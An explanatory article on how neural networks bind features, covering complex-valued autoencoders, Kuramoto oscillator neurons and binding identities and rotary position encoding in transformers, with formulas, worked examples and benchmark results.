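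GPT-2 XL's neurons compute an ordinary sum of their inputs, so the inputs in Pichat and colleagues' "categorical phasing" have no phase. The closest counterpart in the brain is the plain summing of inputs, which von der Malsburg thought was not enough for binding. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) similarly distinguishes ordinary artificial neurons, which roughly model how intensely a neuron fires, from oscillatory ones, which model communication through changes in rhythm. "Phasing" is therefore a misleading name for what happens in an ordinary artificial neuron, even if binding by synchrony turns out to be right.

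### Networks that use complex numbers

Some artificial networks do have phases. In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022), Löwe, Lippe and colleagues built one in which each activation is a complex number, with a size and an angle. The size represents how strongly a feature is present, and the angle, or phase, represents which other features it belongs with. The researchers trained the network only to reproduce images, without giving it the objects' locations.

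All the pixels start with the same phase, and each layer learns how far to shift it. Each neuron also reduces the influence of inputs that are out of phase. Leaving out the learned constants, it computes

size of output = ½ × (size of the weighted sum) + ½ × (weighted sum of the sizes)

If two inputs have sizes 2 and 1, weights of 1 and the same phase, the result is ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3. If they have opposite phases, the result is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, the same as if the weaker input were absent. The same connection can therefore affect the result for one image but not for another.

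To test whether the phases separated objects, the researchers sorted pixels into groups by phase and compared the groups with the real objects. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance. They compared the network with Slot Attention, which stores each object in a separate vector, and with an older design that added phases only after training.

| Small greyscale images | Complex-valued network | Slot Attention | Older phase network |
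|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Three shapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| A handwritten digit and a shape | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Removing the part of the formula that weakens out-of-phase inputs lowered the score on images of two shapes from 1.00 to 0.07. This is good evidence that the interaction between phases matters, because without it there was no advantage in giving different objects different phases.

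The number of objects in an image limited the network more than their variety did. Its score fell to 0.67 with four objects per image, but stayed at 0.97 when each image contained two shapes out of five possible ones. The evaluation also used the correct number of objects to form the groups, and the method did not yet work on colour images. *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) describes a later design in which the connection weights are complex numbers too. The phases start at random, and the network revises them over several passes through the image.

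### Networks of artificial oscillators

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, took phase further by making neurons pull one another into step. They started from the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how oscillators synchronise. If θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, then

rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + sum over j of Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Each oscillator has its own speed, ωᵢ. A positive connection Jᵢⱼ pulls it towards the phase of oscillator j, and a negative one pushes it towards the opposite phase.

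Miyato and colleagues replaced the phase with an arrow of length 1, xᵢ, which can turn in more than two dimensions. At each step the network computes

Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + sum over j of Jᵢⱼxⱼ)

new xᵢ = (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / length of (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ)

The first term turns the arrow at its own speed. The second term adds the pull of the input, cᵢ, to the pull of the other neurons. "Proj" removes the part of this combined pull that lies along the arrow, because the arrow can turn but not change length. γ sets the step size, and the division returns the arrow to length 1.

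Suppose an arrow points along (1, 0), its only neighbour points along (0, 1), the connection is 1 and γ is 0.5. With no input and no rotation of its own, the arrow moves to (1, 0.5), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) when divided by its length. It has turned about 27 degrees towards its neighbour. With a connection of −1, it would turn about 27 degrees away.

The researchers tested the network on CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects. The table gives a score like the one above, multiplied by 100 and calculated only for pixels that belong to objects. The other three models store objects in separate vectors.

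| Model | Standard scenes | New shapes and materials | Camouflaged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 62.4 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| BO-SA | 80.5 | 86.5 | 63.7 |
| ISA-TS | 92.9 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| Oscillator network | 88.5 | 87.7 | 77.0 |

The oscillator network was competitive, but it did less well on a measure of how closely each group of pixels overlaps with a real object. It scored 59.7 on the standard scenes, while the best of the other models scored 68.7. After training on ordinary photographs, the oscillator network separated objects in two collections of natural images better than DINO, a well-known vision transformer, but a newer model called SPOT beat it on one of the collections.

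To test whether the oscillators caused the improvement, Miyato and colleagues also trained networks that repeated their layers in the same way but used ordinary neurons. The oscillator networks did better on all five sets of computer-generated images. They also did better on Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits than the training puzzles. Running more steps raised the share of puzzles solved from 17% to 52% with oscillators, and from 14% to 34% with ordinary attention layers. The oscillator network reached 89.5% by attempting each puzzle from 4,096 random starting points and choosing the most stable result.

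Unlike the brain's neurons and those in Löwe's earlier network, these neurons cannot show that their features are absent, because every arrow has length 1. Miyato and colleagues expect this to make the network poor at tasks that require remembering whether something happened.

Several newer designs combine oscillators with other kinds of network. Fanaskov and Oseledets join them to a Hopfield network, and *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* combines the two approaches described above. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) uses neurons that spike, as the brain's do, and binds features through the timing of the spikes.

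Other researchers have put synchrony into attention itself. Miyato and colleagues' best object-discovery network still used standard attention to set how strongly parts of an image influence one another. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) replaces that calculation with a formula for synchronisation. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) keeps the softmax but represents tokens by phases, so that each token's phases move towards those of the tokens it attends to.

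### How transformers bind without synchrony

Standard transformers have no oscillators, yet they can keep track of which property belongs to which person or thing. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how Pythia and LLaMA models do this. A typical text said that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds matching tags, which they call binding identities, to the vectors of a person and a country:

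vector at "Alice" = information about Alice + person tag 1

vector at "France" = information about France + country tag 1

"Bob" and "Thailand" get the second pair of tags. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags without changing the names or countries, the models tended to connect Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Tags that were close together were also harder for the models to tell apart.

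A binding identity serves much the same purpose as a phase in von der Malsburg's theory, because both mark which things belong together separately from what each thing is. But the model stores a binding identity as a direction in a vector, so binding doesn't depend on simultaneous firing.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes a more general account based on vector symbolic architectures, an older method for storing structured information in vectors. One version binds a role to its content by multiplying the two vectors number by number. If the role "colour of the T" is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "blue" is (1, 1, −1, −1), the bound vector is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying this by the role again gives back "blue".

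Dhayalkar compares an attention head's keys to roles and its values to their contents, so that a query for the colour of the T would retrieve "blue". This works best when the keys are very different and the head concentrates on few tokens. Otherwise the head mixes several contents, which might explain why models sometimes confuse variables in a logic problem.

The paper proposes an interpretation of attention but does not test it with experiments. The comparison is also loose, because a head computes a token's key and value from the same vector rather than multiplying them together. The head can therefore retrieve the right colour only if that vector already contains information about both the T and its colour, or if the two share something like a binding identity.

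Many transformers, including Llama, use something like phase to represent word order. Rotary position encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If a pair turns by 10 degrees per token, its rotations at positions 2 and 5 differ by 30 degrees, as do those at positions 102 and 105. The dot product of a query and a key therefore depends on how far apart the tokens are. Other pairs turn at different speeds, which lets the model distinguish short distances from long ones.

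These angles mark position, while the phases in Löwe's network mark which features belong together. In "the T beside the brown R is blue", the word "brown" is closer to "T" than "blue" is, so a network that relied on distance alone would assign the T the wrong colour.
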